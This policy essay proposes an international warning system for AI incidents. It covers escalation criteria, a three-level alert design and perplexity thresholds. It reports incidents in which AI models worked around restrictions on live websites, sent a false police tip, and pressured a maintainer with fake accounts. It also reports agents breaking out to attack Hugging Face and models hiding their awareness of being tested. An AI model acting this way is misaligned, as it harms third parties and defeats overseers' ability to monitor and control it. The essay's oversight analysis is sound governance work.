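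To judge irreversibility, the assessor estimates *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1, with separate estimates for stopping the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. The total damage is then (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is their number and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. For example, if an incident costs each of 1,000 hospitals $1 million and reaching a new normal costs $50 million, the total is $250 million when a fifth of the damage is permanent and $1.05 billion when all of it is.

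The assessor rarely knows *D* at the start and so uses the worst value that fits the first reports. This is sensible when harm is spreading quickly. But for effects on society, such as lost public trust, a severe outcome is plausible for almost any incident, so following the rule could lead to too much escalation.

### What the tests found hard to apply

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents, and on variants of them.

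| Result | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Escalate | State-backed hackers' use of Anthropic's coding tool; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; disinformation planted for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
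| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police before a school shooting in Canada |

The criteria worked best for single, severe events with a traceable cause, such as the hacking campaign. They were much harder to apply to harm that builds up across many people. Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but a single image might rate only level 2 or 3. The severity scale had no good measure of distress or emotional dependence, and it did not adjust for child victims. The paper attributes the deepfake case's escalation to its combined severity in one passage and to its spread across borders in another. An official with only a few hours to decide will struggle to apply criteria that their own designers could not apply consistently in hindsight.

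Continuous harm poses a different problem, because it could lead to permanent escalation. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind crosses borders all the time, so it would always meet the sixth criterion. A permanent escalation would mean little, like an emergency declaration in its thirteenth year. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when the rate rises well above an agreed baseline, as banks do with fraud, but nobody has agreed on the baselines yet.

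The tests also exposed problems in existing law. A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but will probably never see the injuries that would make the theft reportable under SB 53. In the EU, an engineer would have to decide under time pressure whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Companies hold much of the evidence and have little incentive to share it. Even their data would not have helped with the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies and journalists found while developers' systems showed no sign of it.

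The test used ten incidents, chosen for variety and judged by the designers themselves, so it cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The results are also open to doubt because the testers discarded the military case as out of scope, although the proposal excludes no field and they thought that case the most severe of the ten. The exercise is still useful because it shows which questions people could not answer. In a shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend adopting imperfect working definitions now and improving them with use.

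### Preparing for a loss of control

Hardly anyone has planned a response to the third immediate trigger, a developer that may be unable to shut its system down. Two 2025 reports from RAND, a US research organisation, were among the first attempts to plan one. Somani and colleagues set out how organisations should detect, escalate and contain a loss of control, emphasising coordination between them. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions it would need.

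To detect incidents, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how people use their models and that companies renting out computing power watch for signs of an AI copying itself. They also suggest setting up direct channels between developers and the authorities in advance, and holding regular exercises that simulate past incidents and near misses.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system works against its operators. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, and a series of steps for hostile systems that governments authorise one at a time. The steps begin with closer monitoring and isolation of the system, go on to network shutdowns and a coordinated international response,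 and end with shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, whatever the collateral damage. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential when a system runs in several countries.

The paper does not explain how anyone would detect a loss of control or verify a report of one. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should work even if detection is poor, and that the most extreme events may be easier to recognise. This argument may hold for circuit breakers, which do little harm when triggered by mistake, but it is much less convincing for shutting down networks or power supplies, where a false alarm would do enormous damage. Officials would want strong evidence first, and by the time the evidence was unmistakable, containment might no longer be possible.

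Some developers have set their own triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. As with the Zika declaration, Anthropic acted before there was proof. But a company can withdraw a voluntary trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

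### Two disclosures in 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

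In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The deadlines in SB 53 and the EU Code would not have prevented most of this delay, since they begin only when the company knows. The tip probably wasn't reportable under SB 53 anyway, because it injured nobody and did not involve deceiving the developer. An assessor using the criteria of Gomez and colleagues would probably discard the tip on its own, but might see a pattern after grouping it with the other website incidents. Only Anthropic had the records to make that connection. The harm was slight, but two months is a long time for a developer not to know what its model did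 during a test.

The second disclosure went much better, at least for the governments that were told first. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

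Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

The companies had a good reason for secrecy that health officials rarely have, because hackers could learn from a public description of the weakness. But the companies and the US government decided which countries to warn early. For AI, no organisation has a duty like WHO's to warn all countries in confidence. The existing rules also fit the event poorly, since nobody had been harmed and no system had malfunctioned. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the event would probably warrant an alert at most, although the weakness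 could affect every country that uses the cryptography.

### Objections to an international AI emergency

Governments can already do much without a new kind of emergency declaration. Early in 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government offices over data security concerns. EU countries coordinate when a cyberattack affects two or more of them. The cryptography disclosure reached the US and British authorities without any treaty.

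These examples show that existing powers can be enough when a danger falls within an agency's work and the agency hears about it. Gomez and colleagues argue, however, that cybersecurity and financial rules apply to AI incidents only once they disrupt a particular service, and that the European arrangements apply only within the EU. They found no well-developed system that is mandatory, specific to AI and international. Informal warnings also depend on trust, so a country without close ties to the US government has little reason to expect one.

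A harder objection is that governments will not hand the decision to an international body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States also rejected the 2024 IHR amendments, even though WHO's recommendations are only advice. An international body with the power to shut down American or Chinese models is therefore very unlikely in the near future.

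But a declaration need not include that power. A PHEIC doesn't include it, and Gomez and colleagues also want common criteria for escalation with national control over the response. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow agreement on AI incidents between the United States and China, which suggests that both governments will discuss incidents even while they disagree about wider rules. Without a duty to share information, however, an international body would know only what governments and companies chose to tell it.

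The emergency label could also be misused. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. A government could use such a vague power against a company it disliked, or to protect a domestic competitor. A company might welcome an alarm about a rival's model. Gomez and colleagues concede that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the process.

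The risk of misuse is greatest when the same decision both declares an emergency and shuts a system down. An official who can only issue a warning has much less power to abuse, and published criteria would make a politically motivated warning easier to challenge. But even a warning can hurt a company's sales or a country's reputation, as the trade bans after the H1N1 declaration showed, so separating the two powers reduces the risk without removing it.

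## Designing a trigger for an AI emergency

Anyone setting up a warning system for AI would face the choices that WHO's member states have argued about since 2009, starting with who declares an emergency. The design below is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. It assumes a small international office that can warn governments and the public but cannot shut anything down, since governments are unlikely to accept an office with more power.

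### Who decides and who advises

A single official should decide whether to declare an emergency. WHO works this way, which allowed Tedros to declare the 2022 mpox emergency against the advice of most of his committee. A standing panel should advise the official and be able to call its own meetings. In June 2014, WHO staff feared that even convening a committee would offend Guinea. If any three of nine panel members can require a meeting, the official doesn't have to take responsibility for calling one.

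*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments give their AI safety and security institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, under conditions set in advance. The institutes have the necessary technical staff. However, bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) need developers' cooperation to test advanced models before release. An institute that could lose access to models by raising an alarm is in much the same position as WHO was in Guinea.

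Institutes can also cause incidents. AISI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, during its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It would therefore be safer for institutes to supply evidence and panel members while a separate official decides. Panel members should step aside when an incident involves their own institute or employer.

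### Three levels of alarm

In January 2020, some members of the WHO's COVID-19 emergency committee disliked having only a yes-or-no choice about declaring an emergency. But after the WHO declared one, which was its highest alarm, most governments did little for a month. More alert levels for an AI emergency would therefore help only if each level came with its own instructions.

| Level | Condition | Action | Expires after |
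| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Confidential notice | A yes to any question on a fixed list | The office informs all governments, companies preserve their records, and the panel meets within 48 hours | 14 days |
| 2. Public alert | A credible chance that nobody controls the system, with possible effects in a second country | Outside investigators enter the company within three days, the developer suspends the model's unsupervised work online, and hosting companies search for copies | 30 days |
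| 3. Emergency | Attempts to stop the system have failed, and severe harm in several countries is happening or likely | Governments isolate affected systems under their own laws and share staff and information | 14 days |

National laws or contracts would have to make the companies' part binding, because the office could only ask.

Level 1 can use fixed criteria because a confidential notice does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Madhav and colleagues think yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a new respiratory virus is spreading steadily between people, may suit the start of an outbreak, when reliable counts don't exist yet. For AI, the criteria could include whether a system is running somewhere its developer did not authorise, and whether the developer cannot confirm that it can stop the system.

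The higher levels need judgement. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions that together justify escalating an incident before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting damage. No formula can estimate the probability of such harm for an unfamiliar system. A fixed rule might also miss an unexpected kind of harm, as it might have done with Zika.

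Even a fixed list has to define what counts as one event. Madhav and colleagues recall that insurers fought in court over whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center were one attack or two. If 40 copies of an agent turn up at six hosting companies, 40 separate notices would overwhelm the panel, but a single notice might hide the agent's spread. One solution is to treat copies from the same source as one event and require a new panel meeting whenever they appear in another country.

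### Perplexity as a numerical threshold

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a numerical limit for AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

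OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next jump in ability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard.

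A limit of this kind is simple, and developers can agree on it before anything goes wrong. But Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that a limit on loss has three drawbacks. Loss reflects only what a model gains from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and not from reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward it for good results. Developers can also shift the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss alone would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

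Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models supports the first objection. The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. WHO's phase 6 had a similar flaw in 2009, because it measured how far influenza had spread but not how ill it made people.

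The numbers are also hard to check and compare. Each company uses its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, has the same doubts about comparing companies and about ignoring later training, but still finds the measure highly useful and wants every developer to publish its figures.

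A limit on perplexity might also slow progress less than its supporters hope. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, especially once a limit has changed where developers put their effort.

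Perplexity is better suited as a trigger for a meeting than for an emergency declaration. A low perplexity score shows that a company has built a stronger model, not that anything has gone wrong. Kaplan would track several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Any one measure should be enough to require a meeting, so that a company gains little by manipulating one of them. The World Bank's pandemic insurance instead required every condition to be met at once, and it paid late.

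### Published reasons, agreed actions and expiry dates

WHO kept the names of its H1N1 advisers secret for more than a year and then struggled to prove that its decision was honest. An AI panel would face more suspicion, because many of the people who understand AI systems best work for the companies that build them. The panel should publish its members' names, employers and shareholdings from the start. With each decision, it should publish its reasons, any dissent and its estimate of the probability of serious harm. Some evidence will have to stay secret, such as details of a weakness that hackers could use, but the panel could set a date for reviewing whether to release it.

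Money is another source of suspicion. Madhav and colleagues think the risk of bias is a bigger problem when the body that declares an emergency also receives the funds released by the declaration. The AI office's budget should therefore not depend on how many alerts it issues.

Those who agree on emergency actions also need to agree on how to end them. AISI did this on a small scale after the incident with Mythos 5. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Stating the conditions beforehand made it easier for outsiders to judge whether AISI was resuming too soon.

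The polio emergency is in its thirteenth year partly because continuing it requires so little justification. An AI alert should lapse on a fixed date unless the official publishes new reasons to renew it, not just a repeat of last month's statement. Renewal should still be quick, because a slow but real danger could outlast the deadline.

### When the evidence is inside one company

The evidence of an AI failure may exist only in the developer's records, whereas in an outbreak patients go to clinics and laboratories abroad can test their samples, as one in Lyon did with samples from Guinea in 2014.

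The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several such warning signs. Hugging Face noticed and announced the break-in, but OpenAI took ten days to tell it whose agents were responsible, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

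Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They needed six days inside OpenAI to work out how roughly 700 agents had cooperated (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026), which nobody could have done from outside the company.

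A company can also overlook evidence in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 cybersecurity test records that found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. The detection delay was about seven months, more than twice as long as for Ebola in 2014 or 2026.

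But digital records also have an advantage over patients, because investigators can search them again later. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A health ministry cannot re-examine everyone who had a fever last winter. Such searches are possible only if companies keep the records, so preserving them may be the most valuable action at level 1.

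The office should also accept reports from companies that rent out servers and from victims of attacks, as WHO does with press reports. These companies and victims can notice the effects of a failure before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

### No growth rate and no past case

When the COVID-19 committee first met, it already had an estimate of how easily the virus spread. A panel facing the first serious loss of control over an AI system would have no comparable estimate. The incidents of 2026 mostly began in cybersecurity tests, and no developer has reported a system that it could not eventually stop. Those incidents provide little evidence of how fast such a system would spread.

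The speed would depend on the system. An agent that works by sending requests to its developer's service stops when the developer cuts off access, but an agent with its own copy of the model's weights can continue on any computer powerful enough to run it. An AI panel therefore needs to know whether the agent has the weights as much as a health committee needs to know whether a virus spreads between people. Investigators should try to find this out first, and the panel should assume the agent has the weights until they know.

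The lack of past cases also means the panel cannot check its thresholds against history. Nearly all its test cases would be invented, and the people who invent them may share the blind spots of the people who wrote the trigger.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike viruses, AI models can change their behaviour because they are being watched, as governments sometimes do. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

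A model that suspects it is being tested will not necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined what Anthropic had published about the same model. In 43% of the audit records, Anthropic's reviewers judged that the model's awareness of being tested had affected a choice it made. But cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer than it is.

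A model's written output does not reliably show whether it has recognized that it is being evaluated. In AISI's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

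A trigger should therefore give bad test results more weight than good ones. Misbehaviour in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. The negative Ebola results in Bunia were similarly weak evidence. Before lowering an alert, the panel should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as network traffic and bills for rented servers. A capable agent might tamper with these records too, so it helps if another company holds copies.

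### A worked example

Suppose a hosting company finds an AI agent running on 12 servers that someone rented under a false name. The agent uses a model from a developer in another country, which says nobody authorised this. A slightly similar incident has already happened, during a test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. A model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI reported that the attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

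The table follows the invented incident for 30 days, with two possible endings.

| Time | What people know | Level | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | The developer has cut off the agent's access to its service. Nine servers have stopped and three are still working. Nobody has reported any harm. | 1 | The office notifies governments in confidence. The companies preserve their records, and the panel arranges to meet. |
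| 7 days | The three servers hold an encrypted model that nobody can identify. Hosting companies in two more countries have found similar accounts. The panel sees a 15% chance that the agent has the developer's weights. | 2 | The official issues a public alert and gives the 15% estimate. Investigators enter the company, and the developer suspends the model's unsupervised work online. |
| 30 days, harmless | The encrypted model is a small one that anyone can download. An employee's faulty test script rented all the servers. | None | The official ends the alert. The investigators publish a full account. |
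| 30 days, serious | The weights belong to the developer's unreleased model. Copies reappear in six countries after hosting companies delete them, and one has disrupted a hospital network. | 3 | The official declares an emergency. Governments isolate the affected systems and share what works. |

If the evidence were still unclear after 30 days, the alert would lapse unless the official published new reasons for it, such as a new copy in another country. Failure to break the encryption would be a reason to keep investigating under a level 1 notice, but a weak reason to keep the public alert in force.

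The first row is optimistic because it assumes the developer recognises its own model within a day. Hugging Face waited ten days to learn whose agent it was, so level 1 has to apply even when that is unknown.

If the incident proves harmless, the panel was not wrong, because it put the chance of the feared outcome at only 15%. If every public alert rested on a 15% chance, about 17 in 20 would end without that outcome. Governments should hear this before the first alert, because afterwards it will sound like an excuse. Some people will still remember only the alarm, and research on tornado warnings suggests that repeated false alarms can do some damage.

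The cause of a false alarm matters as well. A faulty script that behaves just like an escaped agent is a good reason for an alert, but a faulty detector that sets off an alert every month would teach people to ignore alerts, as the broken dam sirens did in Carnation. The outside investigators should state plainly in the published account which kind of mistake it was. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency after the Hugging Face attack. When a company is the only source, people can suspect it of either playing down the incident or exaggerating it.

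The developer might lose more trust in the system than the public does, because it cooperated on the first day and then lost more than three weeks of its model's online work, and perhaps some customers. The next developer might take longer to admit that an agent is its own, much as governments may hesitate to agree to a PHEIC after the travel bans of May 2026. Short suspensions would reduce this problem, as would a rule against penalizing companies for reporting promptly.

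### Building credibility before an emergency

A new office would start without a track record to support its first alert. It could build one by running exercises, publishing reports of near misses and making forecasts that people can check.

Exercises are the easiest of these to arrange. Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested their criteria partly by asking what evidence was available at different times, as in a cybersecurity exercise. A live version would also show whether the contact offices answer at night and whether companies can find the right records. Some scenarios should turn out to be harmless, or participants will learn that declaring is always correct. But an exercise cannot show how an official will behave when a real company or government objects.

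Published reports of near misses are more persuasive because they reflect badly on the publisher. AISI's account of its July incident, which had caused no real-world harm, was embarrassing for a body that tests other organisations' models. International aviation rules already require no-blame investigations of near misses.

AI companies have less protection when they report incidents. The Rupture Brief reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. States should be able to sue careless developers, but companies may write fewer incident reports if they expect the reports to be used against them in court. A law could prevent that use while leaving companies liable for the conduct the reports describe.

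Scoring the panel's forecasts would test its judgement most directly. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a panel gives each of 20 incidents a 10% chance of becoming serious, and two do, it scores 0.09. An alarmist panel that always says 50% scores 0.25, but a complacent one that always says 0% scores 0.10, almost as good as the panel that got the rate right.

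Serious incidents are rare, so scoring would quickly show that a panel is alarmist but would take a very long time to show that it is complacent. The panel could partly solve this by forecasting smaller, more frequent events, such as whether a second hosting company will report the same agent within a week. Forecasting these events well is only indirect evidence that the panel can judge a catastrophe, but the office could build up a score within a year or two.

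### Warning events in other fields

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Other fields have had such warnings, with mixed results.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and within five months countries agreed on two conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet led only to a non-binding plan. Wilkinson and colleagues add the example of the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks.

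Severity alone does not explain these differences. After Chernobyl, harm had crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft the conventions. Preparation also mattered in protecting the ozone layer. Scientists had warned of the danger in 1974. When others found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, negotiators already had a forum and industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals responsible. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. These are famous cases, however, and nobody has counted the warnings that led to no action.

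Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, countries have not agreed on any duty to notify each other of such incidents. They took about that long to agree on the conventions after Chernobyl, but Chernobyl did far more harm, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements now so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. A list of level 1 questions and a contact office in each country would be a modest start, and neither requires governments to agree on how dangerous AI is.
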